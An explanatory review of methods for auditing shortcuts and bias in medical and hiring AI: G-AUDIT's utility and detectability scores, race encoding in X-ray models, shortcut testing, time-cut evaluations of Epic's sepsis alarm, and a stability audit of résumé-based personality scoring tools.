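*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, a procedure for finding potential shortcuts in training data. The researchers came from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, according to ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026). The same two institutions had earlier developed *Data AUDIT* (2023) for medical images, and G-AUDIT extends that method to text and tables.

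### Utility and detectability

G-AUDIT gives two scores to each cue that the dataset records, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. The first, utility, is the mutual information between the cue A and the label Y:

utility = MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the cue, measured in bits, and H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the cue is known. For the invented hospital's 1,000 patients, the uncertainty about who has a collapsed lung is 0.469 bits. Knowing whether a drain is visible reduces it to 0.206 bits. The drain's utility is therefore 0.263 bits, or 56% of the original uncertainty. The researchers also correct for agreement by chance and rescale the result so that a cue that always matches the label scores 1. The auditor can calculate utility from the labels and the records alone, without training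 a model.

Detectability measures how well a network can predict the cue from the input. The auditor splits the data into several parts, trains a network on all but one of them to predict the cue, and uses it to make predictions for the part left out. The auditor repeats this for each part, so that every case has a prediction Â. Detectability is the mutual information between the cue A and these predictions, MI(A; Â).

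A cue is a risk only if it both predicts the label and can be detected in the input. For example, whether a patient later had surgery may predict skin cancer very well, but a photograph taken beforehand contains no trace of the operation.

### Why the diagnosis can get in the way

However, a network trained to predict that surgery from the photograph would often be right, because it could recognise the cancer and infer that an operation followed. If it recognised cancer perfectly, the surgery's detectability would be as high as its utility, even though nothing about the operation was visible.

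Drenkow and colleagues avoid this by measuring detectability within each label class. They train one network on the malignant photographs and another on the benign ones. Among patients who all have cancer, recognising cancer doesn't help to predict who had surgery. However, this doesn't control for differences between patients with the same label. If surgeons operated mainly on large tumours, a network could still predict surgery from the size of the tumour.

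The correction makes sense when the condition shapes the input, as when a disease changes an image. It can mislead when the inputs describe causes of the outcome, as when a model predicts death from an intensive-care record. Suppose that trauma wounds and infections both raise the risk of death but are otherwise unrelated. Among patients who died, those without wounds are more likely to have had an infection, because something else must have caused their deaths. Looking only at patients who died would create a link between wounds and infection that doesn't exist among patients in general. For such data, G-AUDIT measures detectability across all patients together.

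### Using a watermark to estimate the worst case

The scores are hard to interpret on their own, because a network might rely on a cue with a utility of only 0.05 if the cue is easy to detect. The researchers therefore plant an artificial cue of known utility and measure how much damage it can do.

1. They give each case a yes-or-no mark that matches its label.
2. They reverse the mark in a random share of cases, always fewer than half. The larger the share, the lower the utility.
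3. They insert the mark into the inputs, for example as a watermark at a fixed position in an image, an extra word in a text or an extra column in a table.
4. They train a model on the marked data.
5. They test it on cases where the mark is linked to the label as in training, and again on cases where the mark is always the opposite of the label. The difference in AUC is the worst-case loss.
6. They repeat this for several levels of utility and read off the loss at the utility of the real cue.

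If half the images were malignant, a watermark with a utility of 0.05 would match the label in about 63% of cases.

Drenkow and colleagues call the result an approximate upper bound. It is pessimistic because the watermark is perfectly readable and a new clinic is unlikely to reverse the link completely. But the procedure considers one cue at a time, and a camera, a ruler and a type of lighting that all come from the same clinic could do more harm together than any of them would alone.

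### Skin photographs, clinical notes and intensive-care records

The researchers tried G-AUDIT on ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, after excluding images with incomplete records. The label was whether the lesion was malignant.

| Recorded cue | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
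| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size had the highest values on both scores, with an estimated worst-case AUC loss of about 0.2. Neither attribute has anything to do with cancer, but both can indicate which camera or clinic produced the picture. The researchers had already resized every image to the same dimensions, so the networks must have recovered the original size from other traces.

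An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed these cues. An audit that used an ordinary measure of accuracy might have missed them too. On the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, a network was better at recognising sex (0.74) than image width (0.51). This is probably because sex has two possible values and width has many, so guessing does better on sex.

Skin colour had a utility of about zero, meaning it carried almost no information about malignancy in this collection. A classifier could still do badly on dark skin if it was trained on few examples.

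The second dataset contained 5,201 passages from medical records at Johns Hopkins. Models had to judge whether a doctor's wording stigmatised the patient, for example by casting doubt on what the patient reported. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. This is only partly reassuring, because specialty can act as a proxy for race and sex. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of the paediatrics patients were Black.

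The third dataset covered 34,386 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable cues were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature, which the table represented as a negative number. Ventilator use and drugs such as dopamine were also highly detectable. Detectability is less informative for tables than for images, because the cue is often one of the columns the model receives. The estimated worst-case loss for some cues was again as high as 0.2.

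### What an audit of the data leaves open

G-AUDIT can examine only the cues that somebody has recorded. ChestX-ray14 has no record of chest drains, so Drenkow and colleagues are too optimistic when they suggest that G-AUDIT would have found them automatically, along with X-ray watermarks. Researchers had found both by looking through images. G-AUDIT would also miss pen marks in any collection of skin photographs that has no record of them.

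An auditor can sometimes find an unrecorded cue by investigating a recorded one. ICT&health describes a skin-cancer dataset from two clinics, one of which mainly saw high-risk patients. The clinics used different cameras, and one of them regularly placed a ruler beside the lesion. An auditor who found that image size predicted cancer would have good reason to compare images of different sizes, and might then notice the rulers.

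Someone with medical knowledge also has to decide whether a high-scoring cue is legitimate, because a real sign of disease has high utility and detectability, just as a shortcut does.

The scores also describe a risk in the data and don't establish that any model relies on the cue. The best evidence that the risk is real comes from *Data AUDIT*, which trained hundreds of models and found that its screening reliably identified artefacts that biased them, even ones that people could hardly see. A particular product would still need a paired perturbation test.

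G-AUDIT's advantage is that a developer can run it before training, once for each dataset and task, and then use the ranking to decide which cues to test in the finished model. A hospital that can't see a vendor's training data could run it on its own test data. If image size predicts cancer there too, a good test result might come from the same shortcut. Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data* describes AEquity, a comparable tool from September 2025 that looks for bias in health datasets.

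### Reading race, beans and beer from X-rays

Skin colour was fairly easy to read from the images in the ISIC data but carried no information about the diagnosis. Much of the debate about shortcuts in medical images is about whether findings like this should cause alarm.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally assume is not visible on a scan. The AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from institutions that had supplied no training data, 0.87 and 0.90 on two external sets of chest CT scans, and 0.81 on mammograms.

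The researchers tested several explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index predicted it with an AUC of only 0.55, patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and age, sex, diagnosis and build together with 0.65. Clipping the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density made little difference to the networks' performance, and they usually did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

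The finding may not apply to every kind of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could recognise age and sex from heart ultrasound videos at new institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and didn't carry over well to those institutions. The paper attributes what success they had in predicting race to other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

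Gichoya and colleagues concluded from other studies' reports of unequal performance by race that diagnostic models "appear to make use of this capability to produce different health outcomes". Their own experiments do not establish this, because they did not test whether changing the racial information in an image would change a diagnosis. Unequal performance can have other causes, such as less accurate labels for one group.

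Hill, Koback and Schilling showed in 2024 that a network's success at predicting something from an image can mean very little. Using more than 25,000 knee X-rays, they trained networks to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. These scores are modest, but a knee contains no plausible sign of either habit.

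Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* attributes the networks' predictions to differences they picked up between clinical sites and X-ray machines. Diet presumably also varied between the sites. The researchers had only marginal success in removing such cues, because the networks then learned others. The networks could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

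These images contain information about patients' bean consumption, but it has no obvious use in diagnosing arthritis, so it is implausible that an arthritis model trained on them would rely on it. The clinic where an image was taken could be useful, however, if one clinic saw more severe arthritis than the others. An auditor who found that a model encoded bean consumption would then have detected a real shortcut, the clinic, but mislabeled it.

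### Why a model may ignore what it encodes

*Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) examined the test that Gichoya and colleagues and others had used to look for race inside disease models. In this test, the auditor freezes a trained network and replaces its last layer with a new one, trained to predict race from the same internal numbers the original layer used. If the new layer succeeds, the network encodes race.

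Glocker and colleagues argue that success is necessary for reliance but not sufficient, because the last layer decides which information counts. Suppose a network computes two numbers for each X-ray, x₁ and x₂, and its original last layer adds them:

disease score = x₁ + x₂

Suppose also that two racial groups differ only in x₁ − x₂. A new last layer could identify race perfectly by subtracting x₂ from x₁. But raising x₁ by 1 and lowering x₂ by 1 changes this difference without changing the disease score, so the model does not rely on race even though it uses both of the numbers that encode it.

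The researchers then applied the test to four networks, using X-rays from CheXpert. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each group from the other two.

| Network beneath the new last layer | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease in all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained to detect disease in White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on ordinary photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
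| Untrained, with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The third network had never seen a medical image, so it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosis, but its internal numbers predicted race as accurately as the disease model's did. Even random weights preserved some of the information. These findings are a convincing reason not to treat a positive result as evidence that a model relies on race. A clearly negative result would still be useful, because it would suggest that the model has no racial information to use.

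The disease models may still have used race, and Glocker and colleagues looked into this separately. They drew test sets in which the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. Among patients who had a finding in the original CheXpert test set, the model wrongly reported "no finding" for 23% of Black patients and 20% of White patients. In the balanced set, the figure was 20% for both, so differences between the patient groups could explain the gap.

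Balancing did not close the gap for fluid around the lungs. Among patients who had fluid, the model detected it in 71% of Black patients and 77% of White patients before balancing, and in 72% and 78% after. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, but their statistical tests found an association between race and the fluid score. They relied partly on inspecting plots of the model's internal numbers, and visual inspection could miss a weak effect. Whether race contributed to the gap is therefore unresolved.

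*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) reports that its models for chest X-rays, eye disease and skin disease all encoded age, race and sex, and links this encoding to unequal performance. This is compatible with Glocker and colleagues' argument, which leaves open the possibility that some models rely on what they encode. Identifying those models requires changing the encoding and checking whether the model's predictions change.

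### Training versions that encode more or less

Brown and colleagues' method, shortcut testing, does this by retraining. The developer adds a second output to the model, so that it predicts the patient's age as well as the disease. Both outputs draw on the same internal numbers. At each step of training, the shared part of the network changes according to

shared update = disease gradient + λ × age gradient

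where each gradient is the adjustment that would improve that prediction. With a positive λ, the network learns to encode age more strongly. With a negative λ, training pushes it to discard information about age. At zero, it is an ordinary disease model.

Brown and colleagues trained five networks at each of 25 values of λ, 125 in all. They froze each network and measured how well a new last layer could predict age, much as in the test that Glocker and colleagues criticised. But they then compared this measurement with how unequally the network performed.

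The study measured inequality by fitting one curve to the detection rate by age and another to the false-alarm rate by age, then averaging the sizes of the two slopes. For an average slope s, performance changes by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade of age, so a slope of 0.02 means a difference of about 22% per decade. If the model uses age as a shortcut, versions that encode age more strongly should perform more unequally across ages.

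The table gives the rank correlation between encoding and inequality, with signs set so that a positive number means stronger encoding went with greater inequality.

| Diagnosis and patient trait | Training data | Correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Original | 0.22 | Yes (p = 0.016) |
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Age and illness tightly linked | 0.67 | Yes |
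| Fluid around the lungs, age | Ages balanced | −0.12 | No |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 | Yes |
| Acne, age | Original | 0.18 | No (p = 0.075) |

The first three rows are the best evidence that the method works. In the original X-rays, patients with fluid were on average only three years older than those without it, and the test found a weak shortcut. The correlation tripled when the researchers selectively dropped images to widen the difference to 11 years, and it disappeared when they matched the ages.

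A developer who picked the model with the highest AUC would have picked the most unequal one. The average AUC was 0.882 on the original data, 0.883 on the balanced data, and 0.901 on the data with the strongest shortcut. Among the models trained on that skewed data, discouraging them from encoding age roughly halved the inequality and reduced performance only slightly.

At detecting enlarged hearts, some versions were as accurate as the ordinary model and fairer across racial groups. A developer could use one of those after removing the extra output that predicts race.

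The acne model was much worse at finding acne in older patients, which Brown and colleagues take as an example of unfairness without a shortcut. They suggest that acne might look different in older patients or be labeled less reliably. Both explanations are reasonable, but the evidence for ruling out a shortcut is thin. The correlation of 0.18 is too close to the 0.22 in the first row to treat 0.22 as a shortcut and 0.18 as no shortcut. It would be safer to say that any age shortcut for acne was weak or that the test was inconclusive.

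The method has other limits, some of which Brown and colleagues acknowledge. It indicates whether a shortcut is present in a training procedure but doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. The values of λ must produce models that differ widely in how strongly they encode age or race, and the test set needs enough patients of every age or race for the measure of inequality to be reliable. Discouraging a model from encoding age may also remove real signs of disease that become more common with age, so a change in performance might not be due to age alone. The developer must also know each patient's age or race, so shortcut testing can't discover a cue that nobody recorded.

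A vendor could train more than a hundred versions before selling a product, whereas a hospital that has bought one could not.

### Models that share the same encoding

Recent studies have looked at foundation models, large networks that developers train on many images and then adapt to particular tasks. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared one such model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays. A simple program could infer sex, age and race from the model's internal numbers more accurately than the radiologists could from the images.

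*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what these models encode from what a diagnosis built on them uses. The distinction matters because several products may share one foundation model but have different last layers. They would all encode race equally well, but one could use it in diagnosis while another did not, so an auditor would have to test each product.

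## The Epic sepsis alarm and information from doctors' own orders

Models that use medical records often have treatments among their inputs. A warning system can then score well by detecting treatments that doctors ordered because they already suspected the illness, much as an X-ray model can by detecting a chest drain. The best-documented case is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that contributes to about a third of US hospital deaths.

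The alarm is part of Epic Systems' medical-record software, which covers 54% of US patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024). It gives each hospital patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

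*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019) lists the model's kinds of input as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures. Medications and procedures record what clinicians did, and a laboratory result exists only if somebody ordered the test.

The training label also depended on clinicians. Epic identified sepsis from hospital billing codes and set its onset at the time the clinician intervened, according to MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021). Training therefore rewarded the model for predicting what clinicians would do, and one order is a good predictor of further orders.

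### What hospitals knew before 2021

By 2021 the model had 170 customers representing hundreds of hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, but nobody had published an independent validation. Bennett and colleagues had tested it on 8,206 stays at five Colorado hospitals, but one of the researchers worked for Epic. They reported an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the hospitals' existing warning score.

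Their paper also reported that the model reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, a warning sign because doctors often order that test when they suspect sepsis. Part of the delay may have occurred because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan published the first independent validation in June 2021. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, with sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The AUC for predicting sepsis before its onset was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Alerts were most likely to help the patients with sepsis who triggered one and had not received timely antibiotics, but there were only 183 of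 these, 7% of those with sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had used a low threshold, suited to a team that accepts more false alarms to catch more cases, and had skipped the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC. Epic also pointed to Bennett and colleagues' results and said that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs.

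One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that he attributed the disagreement to different definitions of when sepsis begins. Differences between hospitals probably contributed too. The university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of nine hospitals that linked the model's performance to the kind of patients a hospital treats.

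### Counting only the scores that came before an order

The 2021 test counted predictions made up to the time patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, but doctors have often started treatment by then. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier cut-off. It covered 77,582 stays at the same hospital from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria.

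An invented example shows why the cut-off matters. Four patients develop sepsis, and the table gives each patient's highest score up to each of three points in time. Four others never develop it, and their highest scores are 10, 5, 2 and 0. A score of 6 or more triggers an alert.

| Patient with sepsis | Before the first order | Before meeting the criteria | Before discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 30 |
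| B | 4 | 8 | 25 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 20 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Cases with an alert | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

The model's output is the same in all three columns. The staff learned something new only from patient C's alert, because patients A and B triggered alerts only after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and D only after meeting the criteria. The model still looks perfect when every score up to discharge is counted, because each patient with sepsis eventually scores above 10.

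Kamran and colleagues did the same with the real scores, taking the highest one before each cut-off.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases with an alert | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before an order for fluids | 0.61 | – | 8% |
| Before the first order for antibiotics or fluids | 0.55 | – | – |
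| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before the first order for a lactate test or blood culture | 0.49 | – | – |
| Before the first of any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The alarm at this hospital therefore could not pick out patients with sepsis before clinicians began to act, which is a serious failure in an early-warning system, whatever the cause.

### How much of the drop comes from the orders

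An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less information. The typical patient with sepsis had 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 on meeting the criteria. To estimate how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 before the criteria to 0.51 before the first order, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. On this comparison, 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 drop would have happened even if it had not used orders. The remaining 0.06 may reflect its use of orders, but the two models differed in other ways too.

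Taking each patient's highest score creates a further problem, because a longer stay gives more chances of a high score. Patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours but met the criteria after only 5, while patients without sepsis stayed 86 hours. Suppose the score were a random number, redrawn every hour. If one patient has m hours of scores and another has n, the chance that the first has the higher maximum is

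m / (m + n)

With these medians, a useless score would have an AUC of about 268/354 = 0.76 when the calculation includes every score up to discharge, and 5/91 = 0.05 when it includes only scores from before the criteria were met. Real scores change slowly, so the distortion must be far smaller, but it would exaggerate the fall from 0.87 to 0.62. A similar distortion might also explain why the final AUC of 0.47 was significantly worse than guessing.

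The first version of Epic's model relied on antibiotics. The best evidence is its formula, because a logistic regression relies on every input that has a weight, and Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) state in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version used antibiotics as predictors. Corporate documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* also show that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders in the next version. The way Epic defined onset makes it very likely that antibiotics predicted the label in training.

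The size of the effect is unknown. Kamran and colleagues only hypothesize that the antibiotic input caused the poor results. The large drop before blood cultures doesn't show that the model used culture orders, because a culture may mark the moment when a patient becomes visibly ill. The seven-hour lag in Colorado could mean that the model relies on doctors' actions or that it is slow. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary from October 2026, goes too far in stating that the model "had learned clinician suspicion, not physiology".

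A hospital with the formula could have settled this with a paired perturbation test, which would have meant deleting the antibiotics from stored records, recalculating the scores and counting the alerts that disappeared. None of these evaluations included this test.

### Whether a late alarm can still help

Epic responded to the 2024 study by saying that the same model had helped patients elsewhere. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that published studies had found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner. The 44% figure comes from a study that compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, consider that study highly prone to bias, partly because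 extra attention to sepsis may have led the hospital to count milder cases.

A randomised study in the emergency department at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, provides stronger evidence that the alarm helps. Patients whose clinicians could see the warnings received antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients did not receive antibiotics any faster. The MetroHealth results needn't conflict with the time-cut test. If a nurse's order for a lactate test raises the score, the alert may pass the nurse's suspicion on to a doctor or pharmacist who hasn't yet looked at the patient. That would be useful, although a simple rule that sent a message after every lactate order might do the same.

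### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, a spokesperson said in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). It also recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data. The new version combines many decision trees and still uses medications and procedures as inputs. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

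Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, after each had tuned it and put it into use. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scores from before the onset of sepsis, and was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The new version also did better than the old one on both measures in the same patients.

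This is good evidence that the new model depends much less on orders. But its AUC of 0.80 can't be compared directly with the old model's 0.47, because the new study included emergency patients who went home within hours, most of whom are easy to tell from patients with sepsis. On these patients even the old version scored 0.65 to 0.84 before onset. The model was also live, so an alert could have prompted the antibiotics and cultures that the researchers then used to identify sepsis. They found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely.

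Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the Boston area. They ran a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters in 2024 and stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. The AUC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, and it did not fall when they counted only scores from before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

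The paper concludes that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with the lactate result. However, a summary measure of precision (the share of alerts that are correct) rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off. Precision usually rises when more of the patients are ill, so the cut-off may have left a sicker group in which sepsis was harder to pick out. The lactate result is therefore a reason to test further, but it does not prove that the model used a shortcut.

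In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much the model's measured performance depends on the scoring method. They ran the new version silently, without local training, during 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals. Using each patient's highest score gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each correct one. Comparing patients hour by hour, based on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, gave an average AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each correct one. Hourly comparison removes the advantage a model gets from differences in length of stay. Tuttle and colleagues did not exclude scores recorded after the first order, so their study doesn't show how the model performs with both precautions.

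All three studies use Sepsis-3 labels, which depend on cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated is labeled as not having it. The definition also sets the onset late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians and found that they would start antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time.

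### Running the test before anyone sees an alert

A time-cut test requires the stored scores, the times of clinicians' orders, and the time each patient met the criteria. It doesn't require the model's weights or training data. At Michigan the alarm was already in use, so the researchers only had to retrieve the records. The silent runs in Boston show that a hospital can collect the same data before any alert reaches a clinician. The Tufts run took 11 weeks and captured 1,049 cases of sepsis. A hospital that can run the model on old records may not need to wait, provided it gives the model only the information staff had entered by the time of each score.

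## Personality-scoring tools tested with altered résumés and videos

Hospitals could test the sepsis alarm because they had its stored scores and their patients' records. People outside a company rarely have comparable data for hiring software. But some vendors sell subscriptions to anyone, so an auditor can buy black-box access.

*Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit that used this access to test Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that predict an applicant's personality from a résumé or an online profile. The researchers, most of them at New York University, ran the tests from November 2020 to September 2021. Both products give scores for DiSC, a personality test with four traits: dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness (which Humantic AI calls "calculativeness").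 Humantic AI also scores the Big Five, which psychologists have studied much more: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. An employer can describe an ideal candidate and rank applicants by how well their scores match.

Humantic AI reported an accuracy of 80% to 100% and Crystal reported 80%, but neither explained how it had measured this. DiSC's website advises against using the test to screen applicants. The researchers tested only whether the products gave the same person the same scores, not whether personality predicts performance at work.

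### Testing what the vendor assumes makes no difference

The researchers call their method a stability audit. It consists of paired perturbation tests in which the auditor chooses what to vary based on how the vendor expects customers to use the product, so nobody has to suspect a particular shortcut. Both products accepted résumés in more than one file format, and both let employers rank applicants with résumés against those with only a LinkedIn profile and compare scores from different months. The vendors were therefore assuming that none of these differences affected the scores.

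1. The auditor writes down what the vendor assumes makes no difference.
2. The auditor collects inputs like those that employers would submit.
3. The auditor makes two versions of each input that differ only in that respect.
4. The auditor submits both versions and records the scores.
5. The auditor tests whether the applicants' order has changed and whether scores have risen or fallen overall.

The 94 participants were graduate students in computing, data science and engineering. They supplied 89 résumés, 92 LinkedIn profiles and 32 Twitter accounts. The subscriptions cost $2,250 for Humantic AI and $754 for Crystal.

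An invented example shows why the last step needs two tests. Suppose five applicants score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 when they send PDF files. If plain text adds 10 points to every score, the order stays the same, but an employer who receives a mixture of formats will favour the people who sent text. If plain text instead makes the top and bottom applicants swap scores, the average stays the same but the wrong person gets the interview. Spearman's rank correlation measures changes in order:

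ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here dᵢ is the change in applicant i's rank and n is the number of applicants. The correlation is 1 when every score rises by 10, and 1 − (6 × 32)/(5 × 24) = −0.6 when the two applicants swap. The researchers required a correlation of at least 0.90. A standard textbook calls 0.90 the "bare minimum" for decisions about individuals and recommends 0.95.

The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether increases outweigh decreases, to detect shifts in score level. They ran it 20 times for Crystal and 99 times for Humantic AI. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of the 99 tests would be significant by chance even if nothing affected the scores. The strict Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0025 for Crystal and about 0.0005 for Humantic AI. They also applied the milder Benjamini-Hochberg correction,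 which compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05 divided by the number of tests.

### A blank page with an email address

Early in the audit, the researchers noticed that Humantic AI often produced the same profile from a résumé containing a LinkedIn address as from the LinkedIn page itself. They suspected the tool was ignoring the résumé. To check without affecting the participants, they used their own LinkedIn accounts, with their own or made-up email addresses. They submitted a résumé with an email address and a LinkedIn address, then a PDF that was blank except for the same email address. For the blank page, Humantic AI returned the same personality scores, along with a name, photograph and job history from LinkedIn.

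Humantic AI had stored a link between the email address and the LinkedIn profile, and it reused the link whenever the email address appeared, however different the new résumé was. When one participant's résumé listed references, Humantic AI linked a reference's email address to the participant's profile. The researchers also changed the score of a linked LinkedIn profile by submitting a résumé that contained the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

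A paired test assumes that scoring one version doesn't affect the score of the other. Humantic AI could have returned the same stored profile for both versions of a résumé, which would have made the product look perfectly stable. The altered résumés might also have affected participants' scores when they later applied for real jobs. The researchers therefore removed names, phone numbers, email addresses and social-media links from the résumés in the remaining Humantic AI tests. They found no links between résumés and stored profiles in Crystal.

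Using the original résumés would have overstated the agreement between personality scores from résumés and those from LinkedIn profiles. Of the 84 résumés that the researchers could compare with a LinkedIn profile, 57 contained a LinkedIn address. Across all 84, the correlation between the résumé and LinkedIn scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.71, depending on the trait. Among the 27 résumés that did not mention LinkedIn, it ranged from −0.31 to 0.30.

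Within a week, Humantic AI's staff realized that an audit was under way and offered to collaborate. The researchers declined in order to stay independent, giving up a possible look at the model and its data. They had no reason to believe that the company changed its product in response, but they could not rule it out. An auditor could reduce this risk by asking an ordinary customer to submit some of the same pairs.

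### How stable the scores were

The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations across the traits that each product scored.

| Difference between the two inputs | Crystal (4 traits) | Humantic AI (9 traits) |
|---|---|---|
| None, résumé scored again at once | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| None, résumé scored again a month later | 1.00 | 0.96–1.00 |
| File format of the résumé | 0.82–0.92 (PDF, plain text) | 0.98–1.00 (PDF, Word) |
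| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | Not tested | 0.08–0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23–0.53 | 0.09–0.39 |
| LinkedIn profile, seven to ten months apart | 0.53–0.87 | 0.22–0.77 |

In the repeat runs, Crystal gave identical scores to identical résumés, and Humantic AI's scores changed only very slightly for a few people, so random variation can't explain the low correlations in the other rows.

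**File format.** Crystal fell below 0.90 for dominance and influence. Its steadiness scores came in clusters, with nobody between 40 and 50, so a small change in the input could move a person from one cluster to another. *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (2022), a longer account of the audit, describes two people whose steadiness score was about 30 from plain text and 60 from a PDF, and two others with the reverse pattern. Because such changes cancelled out, the median hardly moved.

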